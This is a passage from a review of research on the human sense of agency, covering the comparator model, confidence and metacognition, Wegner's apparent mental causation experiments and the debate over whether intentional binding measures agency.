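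A task like this may call on a different ability from the one that Fourneret and Jeannerod tested. *Control over self and others' face* (2024) distinguishes familiar actions, where people take their control for granted, from actions with an unfamiliar object, where they have to look for signs of it. It also cites evidence that infants quickly learn to repeat kicks, glances and sucking movements that have an effect. *Perception and control* (2021) measured how well people detected gains and losses of control, and found that the two abilities related to motor learning in different ways.

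Searching for control also poses a problem for the comparator model. To predict how a movement will affect an object, a person must already have learned how the object responds to her. She can't learn this until she has worked out which events around her she is causing. Veillette, who takes the point from earlier work, suggests that the nervous system may begin with timing, linking movements to events that occur along with them before it can predict what those events will be like.

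People also seem to sort control into categories. In *Categorical Perception of Control* (Wen, Shimazaki and colleagues, 2020), twenty people tried to detect a 20% change in how much control they had. They were more sensitive to the change when it crossed the boundary between two categories than when it fell within one, much as two shades are easier to tell apart when one looks blue and the other green.

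### Moving a person's muscles for her

In all of these tasks the participant makes a movement and judges something she sees. An experimenter can instead produce the movement with electrodes on the skin. Veillette and colleagues electrically stimulated people's muscles just before they would have moved on their own, and asked them whether they had caused the movement. The experimenters used an adaptive procedure to adjust the timing from trial to trial, which let them control how often participants claimed a movement that the stimulator had produced.

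People's actual agency and the kind of movement were the same on every such trial, yet their answers differed. Veillette and colleagues recorded brain activity from the scalp and found that they could predict the answers from the early sensory response to the stimulation, as well as from later activity. This makes it unlikely that people just made up their answers when asked. But the early response isn't necessarily a feeling, since it might carry information about timing that people use without feeling anything in particular.

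Veillette objects to calling these participants' experience mistaken, because they meant to move and the movement they intended took place, only slightly before they would have made it themselves. Whether "I did that" is true depends on whether "that" means carrying out a plan or contracting a particular muscle. This is a good objection about the experience, but the experimenters asked a causal question, and the correct answer is that the stimulator moved the muscle.

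Brain-imaging studies have mostly relied on altered visual feedback. Seghezzi, Zirone and colleagues (2019), in *The Brain in (Willed) Action*, pooled 14 studies of attributing movements to oneself and 11 of attributing them to something else. Self-attribution was associated with the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and with the posterior insula, the visual cortex and the cerebellum. External attribution was associated with parietal and temporal regions, but a second analysis confirmed only the left inferior parietal lobule. The comparison is indirect, because Seghezzi and colleagues identified the self-attribution regions by contrast with studies of intention, not of external attribution.

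### How well confidence tracks accuracy

People can also judge how reliable their own judgements are. If a participant is surer when she is right than when she is wrong, she has some insight into how well she recognises her own control. To score this, the experimenter has to know how much control she really had. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* (2022) interrupted people's control of a cursor with freezes and jitters of 600 milliseconds, then subtracted the total length of the interruptions from the length of the trial to find the time in control. Four interruptions in a 12-second trial, for instance, would leave the participant in control for 80% of it.

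A common measure of this insight is the M-ratio, which compares the sensitivity implied by a person's confidence ratings with her actual d′. A value of 1 means her confidence draws on all the information behind her answers, and a value of 0 means it is unrelated to whether she is right.

In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, forty people swung a virtual ball around a pole to hit a target, twice on each trial. On one of the two throws, the computer altered either the on-screen angle of the lever they were holding or the flight of the ball. People then chose the throw over which they had felt more control and rated their confidence in that choice. The M-ratio averaged 0.84 for the altered lever and 0.82 for the altered ball, so people's confidence tracked their accuracy well in both cases. But a person's score for one did not predict their score for the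 other (r = 0.06). People may monitor their movements separately from the effects of those movements. Alternatively, a single session may measure each person's M-ratio too roughly to reveal a modest correlation.

Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) asked in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* whether people have any insight into the deviations they fail to report. Thirty-one people steered a cursor with a joystick while in a scanner, and on 79% of trials the computer turned the cursor's path by about 20 degrees. They corrected their course whether or not they noticed the deviation. They reported 67% of the deviations, and reported a deviation on 17% of the trials that had none. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence that nothing had happened averaged 4.63 when they were right and 3.69 when they had missed a deviation. They were less confident when a missed deviation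 had carried the cursor further off course. The M-ratio for their "no" answers was 0.96.

These participants therefore had more insight than Fourneret and Jeannerod's results suggest. The two findings are compatible because the questions differed. A person may faintly suspect that something went wrong with the cursor and still have little idea where her hand went.

How much control people feel over a movement and how sure they are about it appear to be separate judgements. Constant and colleagues showed people a virtual copy of their moving finger, sometimes with a delay, in bright or dim light. When participants chose which of two movements they had controlled more, dim light lowered their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, as it should if people know that they are seeing poorly. When participants instead rated their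 agency over one movement, the ratings fell about 40% less steeply with delay in dim light than in bright light. This could also mean that they were allowing for the poor view, but in an exploratory comparison, the ratings were better explained by a model in which participants spread their ratings over the range of signals they received, without estimating how unreliable those signals were.

Insight may still affect what people believe about themselves. Veillette and colleagues found that how well people detected control was related to their general beliefs about their own agency, and that metacognition accounted for the link. This finding comes from comparing different people, so it can't show that better insight changes anyone's beliefs.

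### What a correct answer may rest on

A participant who gives the right answer may have felt that the movement was hers, worked it out from what she saw, or guessed. If both answers are equally common and she gets 80% right, she might have known the answer on 60% of trials and guessed on the other 40%, getting half of those right by luck. Or she might have had moderate evidence on every trial. Confidence ratings help to identify the guesses, but a confident answer could come from a feeling or an inference.

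Judging whether a seen movement is one's own can take only a very simple inference. Yon and colleagues calculated from their recordings how closely the dot followed the hand on each trial. A program that answered "mine" whenever the match was nearly perfect would outscore every participant without feeling any movement. A bystander who could see both the hand and the dot would also do well. Correct answers may therefore not show a sense of agency, and the same doubt applies when a language model correctly picks out text it has written.

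Some results suggest that people use information a bystander would lack. Pereira and colleagues calculated that if their participants had judged only by how far the cursor strayed, they would have detected 42% of the deviations instead of 67%, with the same rate of false alarms. The participants must have used something else, presumably signals from the moving hand or the commands to it. But they may have used those signals without noticing them, as Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants did when they corrected their lines.

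A person's first impression can also be right and their later judgement wrong. Brøsted's participant who never moved her pencil had the impression that she was not drawing, but after looking at the line she decided that she had drawn it. Her answer counts as a false alarm when it is scored as a judgement of agency, and the score doesn't record that her first impression was correct.

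## Feeling responsible for a movement someone else made

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people ordinarily judge their own actions by inference from what they notice, much as Brøsted's participant judged the line. According to his theory of apparent mental causation, people feel they willed an action when they believe one of their thoughts caused it. If he was right, an experimenter should be able to create this feeling by supplying the right thought at the right moment, even if somebody else makes the movement.

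### Stopping on the swan

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) tested this idea on 51 undergraduates. Each sat across from a confederate, an assistant of the experimenters who posed as another student. Both put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre board mounted on a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys from the book *I Spy*. After about 30 seconds, the participant heard music through her headphones, the signal to stop the cursor within a few seconds. She then marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which gave a score from 0 to 100.

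The participant also heard a word on each trial, supposedly as a distraction, and believed that the confederate was hearing different words. The confederate actually heard only instructions. On four trials, scattered among 23 or 32 others, the instructions were to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop there. The participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before this forced stop, or 1 second after it.

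Participants rated the forced stops at 52 on average, close to the 56 they gave when the confederate let them stop wherever they liked. The ratings also depended on when they heard the word. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) gives averages of 44 when the word came 30 seconds early and 60 when it came 5 seconds early. Ratings were also higher at 1 second early than at 30 seconds early, and fell again when the word came 1 second late. Shepherd calls the 16-point difference statistically significant, but Wegner and Wheatley reported significance for the rise and fall across all four intervals (p < 0.05).

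This curve is based on little data. Wegner and Wheatley excluded trials in which the confederate couldn't force the stop or the cursor ended up nearer to another toy. That left 27 to 40 ratings at each interval, and only eight people had valid ratings at all four.

Participants may also have contributed to the forced stops. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether people drifted towards the named toys when they were free to stop anywhere. On average, the cursor stopped 7.60 centimetres from a toy when participants had just heard its name and 7.83 centimetres away when the word named something not in the picture, but the difference was not reliable. However, a participant who hears "swan", finds the swan, and then feels the board moving towards it might well help it along, and the check doesn't cover that case. Participants said afterwards that they had often searched for the toys they heard named.

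Participants used the scale to rate what they had intended, not what they had caused. Someone who had found the swan and wanted to stop there could truthfully give a high rating even if she suspected that her partner was mostly responsible for the stop. She would be wrong only if she also concluded that her intention had produced it.

### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

Wegner and Wheatley explain their theory with the example of someone looking at a tree on a windless day. She thinks a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, she would probably start to feel that she was moving the branch. She would not feel this if the branch had moved before she thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if she had seen a lumberjack shaking the tree.

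These exceptions correspond to the theory's three conditions. The thought must come shortly before the action (priority), fit the action (consistency), and be its only obvious cause (exclusivity). Wegner and Wheatley took the conditions from research on how people perceive physical causes. People see one billiard ball set another in motion if the first arrives just before the second moves, the second moves in a fitting direction, and no third ball gets in the way.

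Priority has a time limit. Suppose a woman thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, then does it days later without having thought of it again. According to the theory, she will hardly feel that she willed it. Wegner and Wheatley suggest a limit of about 3 seconds, roughly how long a thought lasts before the mind wanders, or at most 30 seconds, roughly how long people can hold something in short-term memory without rehearsing it. Their results are compatible with any limit between 5 and 30 seconds, because they tested no intervals in between.

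People who hold a weight on a chain often think it swings by itself, perhaps because its movement seems inconsistent with their intentions. The weight moves the opposite way from the hand, so they lose track of how its movement follows from what they meant to do.

The evidence for exclusivity comes from facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of someone with a communication disorder at a keyboard. The helpers sincerely believed they were passing on the other person's messages, but they were producing the messages themselves. Wegner and Wheatley describe a laboratory version in which students tried to sense a confederate's answers to easy yes-or-no questions through the confederate's fingers, which rested on theirs. The confederate heard no questions, yet the students answered 87% correctly and attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the confederate. The students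 presumably knew the answers before they pressed the keys, so priority and consistency held, but the confederate was another plausible cause.

### Another person's arms in the mirror

In I Spy, both people had their hands on the board, but in *Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) participants could have no doubt about who was moving. The participant faced a mirror with her arms hidden under a smock. A second person stood behind her and reached forward through the sleeves, so that gloved hands appeared where hers would normally be. This person followed recorded instructions, such as to wave or make the OK sign. Some participants heard the same instructions through headphones. Afterwards, participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had consciously willed them to move, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Wegner and colleagues averaged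 the answers, which included a third, similar question in the last of their three experiments.

| Experiment | What participants heard | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (33 participants) | Matching instructions | 3.00 |
| | Nothing | 2.05 |
| 2 (137 participants) | Matching instructions | 2.46 |
| | Instructions for other movements | 1.77 |
| | Nothing | 1.74 |
| 3 (123 participants) | Matching instructions, 3 seconds early | 2.55 |
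| | Matching instructions, on time | 2.02 |
| | On time, while making small matching movements | 2.87 |
| | On time, while tapping their own legs | 2.32 |
| | Matching instructions, 3 seconds late | 1.71 |
| | Nothing | 1.82 |

Instructions raised the ratings when they matched the movements and came in time, but not when they were wrong or late, as the theory's conditions of consistency and priority predict. In the first experiment, the instructions had no reliable effect on how far participants felt that the arms belonged to them, so there is no sign that the sense of ownership changed along with the sense of agency.

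Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. In the third experiment, people who simply heard the instructions on time gave a rating only 0.20 points higher than people who heard nothing, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of 21. Wegner and colleagues did not test this pair separately, but they found a reliable difference between the four conditions with timely instructions, taken together, and the two without. For the first experiment, they report a t value of 2.68, but the standard deviations they print give about 1.97, just short of the usual threshold for significance. One of those standard deviations, 1.61, also appears for a different question answered by the same group, so it is probably a misprint.

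The effect is also small. Every average is below the midpoint of the scale, and Wegner and colleagues accept that participants almost certainly knew they couldn't control another person's arms. They suggest that participants answered "as if" they could, and that the ratings reflect feelings more than considered judgements. But participants might also have been playing along with an odd question, and given slightly higher ratings when they knew what the arms would do next, without feeling any control. None of the participants in the first experiment could state the hypothesis, which makes deliberate compliance less likely but doesn't rule out playing along in this way.

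In the second experiment, Wegner and colleagues also used a measure that didn't rely on self-report. They measured the participant's skin conductance, which rises with arousal, when the person behind the participant snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the movements. All groups reacted to the first snap, but people who had heard instructions matching the movements reacted more strongly than the others to the second. The size of the reaction was unrelated to how much control people reported (r = 0.05), and Wegner and colleagues interpret the reaction as empathy with the arms, so it isn't good evidence of a feeling of control.

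### Later tests

The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an index of attempts to repeat published research, lists no direct replication of I Spy, successful or failed, among the 1999 entries in its *Studies published in the 1990s*. The index covers only 182 studies from the decade, so an unlisted attempt may exist.

The helping-hands result has more support. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* reports that many experiments have replicated it conceptually, by testing the same idea with other tasks, such as stopping a moving square on a screen or causing someone else's eye movements. *Ageing and agency* describes an experiment closer to the original, in which participants rated their control over an experimenter's arm after a prime that did or did not match its movement. Younger adults gave an average rating of 3.36 when the prime matched and 1.39 when it didn't. The difference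 was smaller for older adults, though the evidence for this age difference was borderline (p = 0.049).

The effect extends to events that a person could influence only by magic. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the experimenters had first led them to think ill of the victim. Conceptual replications support the general idea but are a weak check on the original numbers, because researchers can always blame a failed replication on the new task.

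### Is conscious will an illusion?

Wegner and Wheatley drew a much larger conclusion from this kind of evidence. They argued that unconscious processes produce both the thought about an action and the action itself, and that people mistake the thought for the cause. They compared this error to believing that a magician's rabbit came out of an empty hat.

The experiments support the claim that people can experience causing something they didn't cause, but they don't show that the experience never tracks the cause. A straight stick looks bent in water, yet people can still see the shapes of things. In signal detection theory, a forced stop that a participant claims as her own is a false alarm. Calculating d′ also requires knowing how people respond when they did cause the event.

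I Spy offers one such comparison, and it favours Wegner. Participants rated free stops at 56 and forced stops at 52, so they hardly distinguished the two. But Wegner and Wheatley had designed the task to make it unclear who was stopping the cursor. People do much better in other tasks, such as Yon and colleagues' dot task and Mariano and colleagues' light bulb task. Wegner and Wheatley concede that the real and apparent causes of actions probably correspond some of the time. In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner later made the more cautious claim that experiences of will "frequently depart from actual causal processes".

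Wegner could reply that these tasks show only that people recognise which movements came from their own bodies, not that a conscious thought caused any of those movements. This is a good reply, because people could recognise their movements just as well if an unconscious process had produced both the thought and the movement. I Spy does contain a hidden common cause, since the experimenters chose both the word and the toy. The result therefore suggests that people can believe their thought caused a movement when something else caused both. But the experimenters had to set this up, so the result is no evidence that thoughts and movements share a hidden cause in ordinary actions.

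For that, Wegner and Wheatley relied partly on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who found that brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before people moved a finger, but that they reported intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Shepherd gives two replies. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that 200 milliseconds is long enough for a conscious intention to start the movement. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue that the early activity reflects random fluctuation, and that the brain commits to moving only when this activity crosses a threshold, at about the time people report intending to move. If either reply is right, Libet's result leaves room for conscious intentions to cause actions.

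Shepherd thinks Wegner's experiments show that the experience of acting is malleable, as vision is, but not that it is generally false. He suggests that this experience gives people coarse information about their actions, which lets them notice large errors and change their plans. On this view, people would often miss small corrections, as Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants did, and still be right about what they were doing overall.

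Another reply is that people may not experience their thoughts as causes. A woman who reaches for a cup feels that she is moving her arm, but she need not feel that an earlier thought set it in motion. The I Spy participants were moving the board too, so perhaps they felt that their own hand helped to stop it. They would then be exaggerating their part in the stop, but this is a much smaller error than the one Wegner attributes to them.

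Nahmias (2002) objects that Wegner wants to call conscious will an illusion and still give it an important place in people's lives. Nahmias argues that accepting the theory would threaten people's conception of themselves as free and responsible. This objection concerns how Wegner presents the consequences of his theory, and it leaves open whether the theory is true.

### Thoughts or motor predictions

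The comparator model uses a different kind of evidence. It relies on a prediction made from the motor command, which the person need not be aware of, whereas Wegner's theory relies on conscious thoughts and on what the person knows about other possible causes. The two accounts therefore predict different mistakes:

| What happens | Real cause | Agency on the comparator model | Agency on Wegner's theory |
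|---|---|---|---|
| Her cursor lags by 200 milliseconds, and she doesn't notice | She is | Reduced | Normal |
| She drives to work on her day off without thinking about it | She is | Normal | Reduced |
| She presses a key but believes someone else is guiding her finger | She is | Normal | Reduced |
| A branch moves just after she thinks it will | Something else | None | Some |

Neither account explains all the evidence. Unnoticed delays made the robot's strokes more ticklish, which Wegner's theory does not explain, since the participants' thoughts still came first and still matched what happened. The comparator model does not explain why hearing an instruction made the helping-hands participants feel more in control of the arms they saw, because they sent no motor command to those arms.

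A defender of the comparator model could answer that participants moved their own hidden arms slightly. Some admitted doing so, and those told to make small matching movements gave higher ratings than the other groups with timely instructions (2.87 against 2.29), so motor signals seem to contribute. People who tapped their legs instead gave higher ratings than people without timely instructions (2.32 against 1.76), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so it is uncertain whether a thought is enough without any matching movement. *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency* (Moore, Tang and Cioffi, 2020) reports a growing consensus that the sense of agency draws on both internal motor signals and external cues.

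## Intentional binding and whether it measures agency

The helping-hands participants may have been playing along with an odd question about control. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about timing instead. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the two seem closer together. Psychologists have used this effect, intentional binding, as an implicit measure of agency for more than twenty years, but they still disagree about whether it has much to do with intention.

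### The clock experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras first reported the effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002). Nine participants watched a clock on a computer screen. Its single hand went round once every 2.56 seconds, so it covered one sixtieth of the dial in about 43 milliseconds. After each trial, they typed where the hand had been when a particular event occurred.

The baseline blocks measured how early or late participants judged an event to be when it was the only one in the trial. In one block, participants pressed a key whenever they liked and reported when they had pressed it. In another, they reported when they heard a tone. In a third, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made their right hand twitch, and they reported when it twitched. In the last, the experimenters moved the magnetic coil 7 centimetres back, where the pulse made an audible click but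 caused no movement, and participants reported when they heard the click.

In the remaining blocks, a tone followed the key press, the twitch or the click after 250 milliseconds. Participants timed the first event in some blocks and the tone in others. To find how far a judgement had shifted, Haggard and colleagues subtracted the average error in the baseline block from the average error in the block with both events. For example, participants placed a key press 6 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 21 milliseconds late when a tone followed, a shift of +15. They placed a tone 15 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 31 milliseconds early when it followed their key press, a shift of −46. Overall binding is the first shift minus the second:

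binding = shift of first event − shift of tone = 15 − (−46) = 61 milliseconds

| First event | Error alone | Error before a tone | Shift | Shift of the tone | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 6 ms late | 21 ms late | +15 ms | −46 ms | 61 ms |
| Twitch | 83 ms late | 56 ms late | −27 ms | +31 ms | −58 ms |
| Click, no movement | 32 ms late | 25 ms late | −7 ms | −8 ms | 1 ms |

Relative to the baselines, the perceived gap shrank from 250 milliseconds to 189 after a key press, grew to 308 after a twitch and stayed almost the same, at 249, after a click. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the nervous system has a specific process that binds intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the longer gap after a twitch came from a process that separates events a person cannot have caused.

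The result for the twitch depends heavily on its baseline. Participants placed a twitch 83 milliseconds late when it occurred alone, much later than any other event. When a tone followed the twitch, they placed the twitch only 56 milliseconds late, which was more accurate. Without subtracting baselines, the reported gap between movement and tone is 198 milliseconds for a key press and 240 for a twitch, so the difference between voluntary and involuntary movement is 42 milliseconds instead of 119. Subtracting baselines makes sense because people misplace different kinds of event by different amounts, but a single odd baseline can change the conclusion.

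A second experiment with twelve new people varied the delay between key press and tone. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 at 450 and 11 at 650. When the delay varied unpredictably, the perceived time shifted towards the press by only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay, and slightly away from it at the other two. Binding measured with the clock therefore seems to need an effect that comes quickly and at a predictable time.

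### Why it became the standard measure

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, binding could be a useful stand-in for direct questions about agency, which are awkward when nobody else could have acted. Timing a tone doesn't reveal to participants what the experimenter is studying, and it gives a result in milliseconds that researchers can compare between conditions. Most importantly, the 2002 experiment seemed to show that people bind voluntary actions, but not involuntary movements, to their effects. *Distracted to a fault* describes how binding became "a prolific paradigm in cognitive psychology" once researchers presented it as an indicator of agency.

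Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind this use in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*. Binding is supposed to express the background feeling of agency directly, whereas people's explicit judgements also depend on their beliefs about the situation. Hoerl and colleagues also found it hard to establish exactly how researchers understood binding. Some write as though binding helps produce the feeling, rather than merely indicating its presence.

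Many researchers later stopped using the clock and asked people about the interval directly. Participants either estimate it in milliseconds, as they did in Mariano and colleagues' light bulb experiment, or reproduce it. Dewey and Knoblich had people press a key that produced a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later, then hold down the space bar for as long as the interval had seemed to last. On other trials, participants reproduced the interval between two tones played by the computer. They held the bar for less time when their own key press had started the interval.

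This method is quicker, and Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, point out that it also works for continuous actions. However, it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or that of the effect has shifted. In Dewey and Knoblich's version, the interval also began with a movement and a touch in one condition and with a sound in the other, so people might have timed the two differently whether or not they felt any agency.

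The two methods give different results for longer delays. When measured with the clock, binding had almost disappeared by 650 milliseconds. In Dewey and Knoblich's experiment it was largest at 1,200 milliseconds, and other researchers have found it with delays of up to 4 seconds. Scaling may explain part of the difference, since someone who shortens every interval by a tenth loses 20 milliseconds from a 200-millisecond interval and 120 from a 1,200-millisecond one. But Dewey and Knoblich also raise the possibility that the perceived times of two events can shift without any change in the perceived length of the gap, in which case researchers have been using the same name for two different effects.

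### Binding without an intention

If binding expresses a feeling of agency, it should not occur when nobody acts. The psychologist Marc Buehner tested this in 2012 by having a machine press the button. The participants neither moved nor intended anything, but they still judged the button press and its effect to be closer together in time. Other researchers have found binding when participants watched someone else press a button, and when an experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the button.

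Buehner argues that people bind causes to their effects, and that a voluntary action is only one kind of cause. People expect a cause to come just before its effect, an assumption that the philosopher David Hume made famous. This expectation may make two events seem closer in time when people believe that one caused the other. Hoerl and colleagues compare binding with a related illusion, in which people reverse the order of two events because they have come to believe that the second caused the first.

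This account also offers an explanation for the twitch. A person whose hand jerks because of a magnetic pulse has little reason to think the jerk caused a tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that causal inference explains the separation better than intention does. But the same reasoning should apply to the click, and participants neither bound the click to the tone nor perceived the two as further apart in time than they were.

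Buehner's machine and a participant's own finger differ in more than intention. The finger also provides sensations of movement and touch, and it may look different. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to reduce these differences. Co-author Anil Seth explains in a post of the same title on his blog, NeuroBanter (2019), that the equipment let them compare sequences with and without an intention that were otherwise closely matched. Binding was equally large when people acted and when they did nothing intentional. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to use binding as evidence of agency must first show that it exceeds what causation alone would produce.

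Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment and found that people compressed the interval consistently more on active trials than on passive ones. FORRT's catalogue of replications therefore records a failed replication of *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, which had found equal binding on the two kinds of trial. The new result does not rule out binding on passive trials, so it is compatible with a general causal effect plus some extra binding for one's own actions.

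In the same year, *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) reported the opposite conclusion. The researchers thought the dispute had lasted so long because earlier experiments had not separated intention from other possible causes of compression. They compared people's estimates of the interval after three types of triggering event in a single study, to test intention against all of these causes together. They found no support for a special effect of intention.

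Few researchers still deny that people can bind two events without having acted. The main remaining disagreement is whether acting voluntarily increases binding when the comparison is fair. If it does, the increase is probably smaller than the 2002 figures suggest.

### Attention to the clock

Cao (2023), in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment*, argues that much of the effect comes from using a clock to measure it. Participants who report where the hand was pointing are judging a position, and people tend to see a fast-moving object nearer to the place they are attending to. Cao's clock went round in 1.8 seconds, so the hand moved 50 degrees in the 250 milliseconds between key press and sound. Participants who have just pressed the key know that the sound is coming and can start attending to the hand before they hear it. Those waiting for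 a computer to play the sound don't know when it will come, so they attend to the hand's position only afterwards. Participants who pressed the key will therefore tend to report an earlier position, even if both groups hear the sound at the same moment.

To test this, Cao flashed a small visual probe at one of six positions around the clock's rim and recorded how often people detected it. When the computer played the sound, participants detected few probes before the sound and many after it. When they pressed a key, their detection rate was already high at the press, peaked just before the sound and then fell sharply. They reported the sound 79 milliseconds early after a key press and 34 milliseconds late without one, a difference of 113 milliseconds. In a second group, Cao monitored eye movements to keep participants looking at the centre of the clock. This group showed a difference of 94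 milliseconds and a similar pattern of attention.

Cao then replaced the unannounced sound with one that followed a vibration on the finger. The vibration came 250 milliseconds before the sound, as the key press did, but the participants did nothing. They reported the sound 65 milliseconds early after a key press and 41 milliseconds early after a vibration. The 24-millisecond difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 39 people (p = 0.31).

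This last experiment fits more than one explanation. The participants may have thought the vibration caused the sound, and causal binding would then produce the same result. Ruess, Thomaschke and Kiesel (2019) describe a simpler proposal by Hughes and colleagues, that an action, besides causing an effect, prepares people for it by acting as a warning signal. The vibration would also prepare them. The magnetic click in the 2002 experiment gave 250 milliseconds' warning too, yet it shifted the perceived time of the tone by only 8 milliseconds, which none of these accounts easily explains. Cao's average for the vibration is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 87 milliseconds early to 5 milliseconds late.

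Haggard and colleagues had considered attention in 2002. They cited an estimate that an attended event seems about 12 milliseconds earlier than an unattended one, and said their own effects were much larger. That is true of the tone's 46-millisecond shift, but the key press shifted by only 15 milliseconds. Cao also describes a different bias, which affects where people see the clock hand rather than when they become aware of an event.

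Some evidence suggests that Cao's explanation is incomplete. Cao attributes the later reports of the key press partly to the sound, which draws attention to the clock hand after it has moved on. But Moore and Haggard found in 2008 that when a tone was very likely to follow a key press, people reported the press as later even on trials without a tone. The tone cannot have drawn their attention on those trials, although expecting it might have. Attention to the dial also cannot explain the compression found when people estimate or reproduce an interval, because those tasks don't require them to locate a clock hand.

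### Combining two uncertain times

Intentional binding may also result from the way the brain combines information from different senses. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, point out that when the brain treats two signals as related, it can combine them and give more weight to the more precise one. People have only imprecise information about when they pressed a key and when they heard a tone. If the brain treats these events as related, it may shift its estimate of each event's time towards the other, and shift the less precise estimate further.

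In a simple version of this account, the precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and:

shift of action ÷ shift of tone = precision of tone ÷ precision of action

Suppose a person's estimates of when she acted have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, and her estimates of when the tone sounded have one of 60. Her estimates of the action are then four times as precise, so if the brain pulls the two events together by 60 milliseconds in total, the tone moves four times as far as the action, 48 milliseconds compared with 12. This is close to what Haggard and colleagues found. However, when their participants judged each event alone, the standard deviations were 66 milliseconds for the action and 72 for the tone. With those values, the same formula splits the total shift of 61 milliseconds into about 33 for the tone and 28 for the action, but the measured shifts were 46 and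 15. This check is rough because those standard deviations also include errors in reading the clock.

Combining cues in this way would explain, without appealing to a feeling of agency, why voluntary action can increase binding. A motor command gives the person extra information about when she moved, so she estimates the time of her action more precisely, and this estimate pulls the perceived time of the tone further towards it. Lush and Dienes cite evidence that the tone's perceived time shifts less when magnetic stimulation disrupts a brain area involved in preparing movements, and when people wrongly believe that they did not cause the action. Both findings are consistent with the person having less usable information about when she acted, but they are also consistent with binding being a measure of agency. When they wrote their review, Lush and Dienes knew of no direct test of cue combination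 for the shift in the tone.

Weaker binding when people respond to hypnotic suggestions would support either explanation. According to Lush and Dienes's preferred theory, a person who responds to a hypnotic suggestion acts intentionally but experiences the action as involuntary. If binding tracked the experience, it should weaken even though the action stayed the same. But the theory also holds that highly hypnotizable people have poor access to their own intentions. This would make their estimates of when they acted less precise, which would also reduce the shift in the tone's perceived time.

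Accounts based on timing or causation also count against Haggard and colleagues' suggestion that binding comes from the comparator model's predictions. People bind a tone to their action even when they can't predict which tone they will hear. In *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012) conclude that control over when the effect occurs may be enough to produce binding. They argue that even if motor predictions don't cause binding, it might still help to produce a sense of agency by making an action and its effect seem closer together in time.

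### Binding and what people report

Comparing binding with what people say about their agency is a direct way to test whether binding measures agency. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, used a task in which the two might differ. Twenty people pressed a key 300 times, and a tone followed at random on half the trials. After each press they reported its time on a clock and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought a tone was on the next trial.

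After several key presses in a row have produced a tone, people often expect the next press to produce none. An automatic learning process should instead strengthen the link between press and tone with every pairing. Binding followed this second pattern, as people judged their next key press to have happened later when more tones had come in a row (p = 0.03). Their explicit predictions showed no steady rise or fall (p = 0.64), but they did follow a more complicated curve that Moore and colleagues had expected. The researchers concluded that implicit and explicit agency depend on partly separate systems.

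The explicit measure is the weak point, because participants predicted a random tone but did not say how far they had caused one. A person at a faulty doorbell may expect silence on the next press and still feel that she rang the bell on the last one. Moore and colleagues left out the usual question about causing the tones because nothing else in the task could have caused them. They also analysed the two measures separately, and finding a clear trend in only one is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison would have been.

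Dewey and Knoblich asked participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones. The correlations between binding and these ratings were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 for the three delays, and none was significant.

Noise in the binding measure is unlikely to explain the result. People who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others too, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.72. The ratings were less consistent. People's ratings in the binding task correlated at only 0.33 with their ratings in the sensory attenuation task. Dewey and Knoblich also acknowledge that it was fairly obvious who had caused the tones. When the answer is obvious, people may infer it and ignore any faint feeling of agency, and differences between their ratings may mostly reflect how they use the scale. A task in which people are unsure who acted would be a fairer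 test.

Wen and colleagues list some studies in which binding agreed with explicit judgements of agency and others in which it did not. *Beyond the "urge to move"*, a review that favours binding as an objective measure, also claims a relationship with explicit judgements only in some cases. One of the clearest disagreements comes from a 2011 experiment by Obhi and Hall, described by Dewey and Knoblich, in which one participant started a movement and a second was passively moved along with them. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency.

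The two measures can also give different results when the delay between action and effect changes. People usually report less agency as the delay grows. Binding also declines with delay when people judge times using a clock, but it can increase when they reproduce the interval, as Dewey and Knoblich found. A researcher who treated binding in milliseconds as an amount of agency could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of delay, depending on the method.

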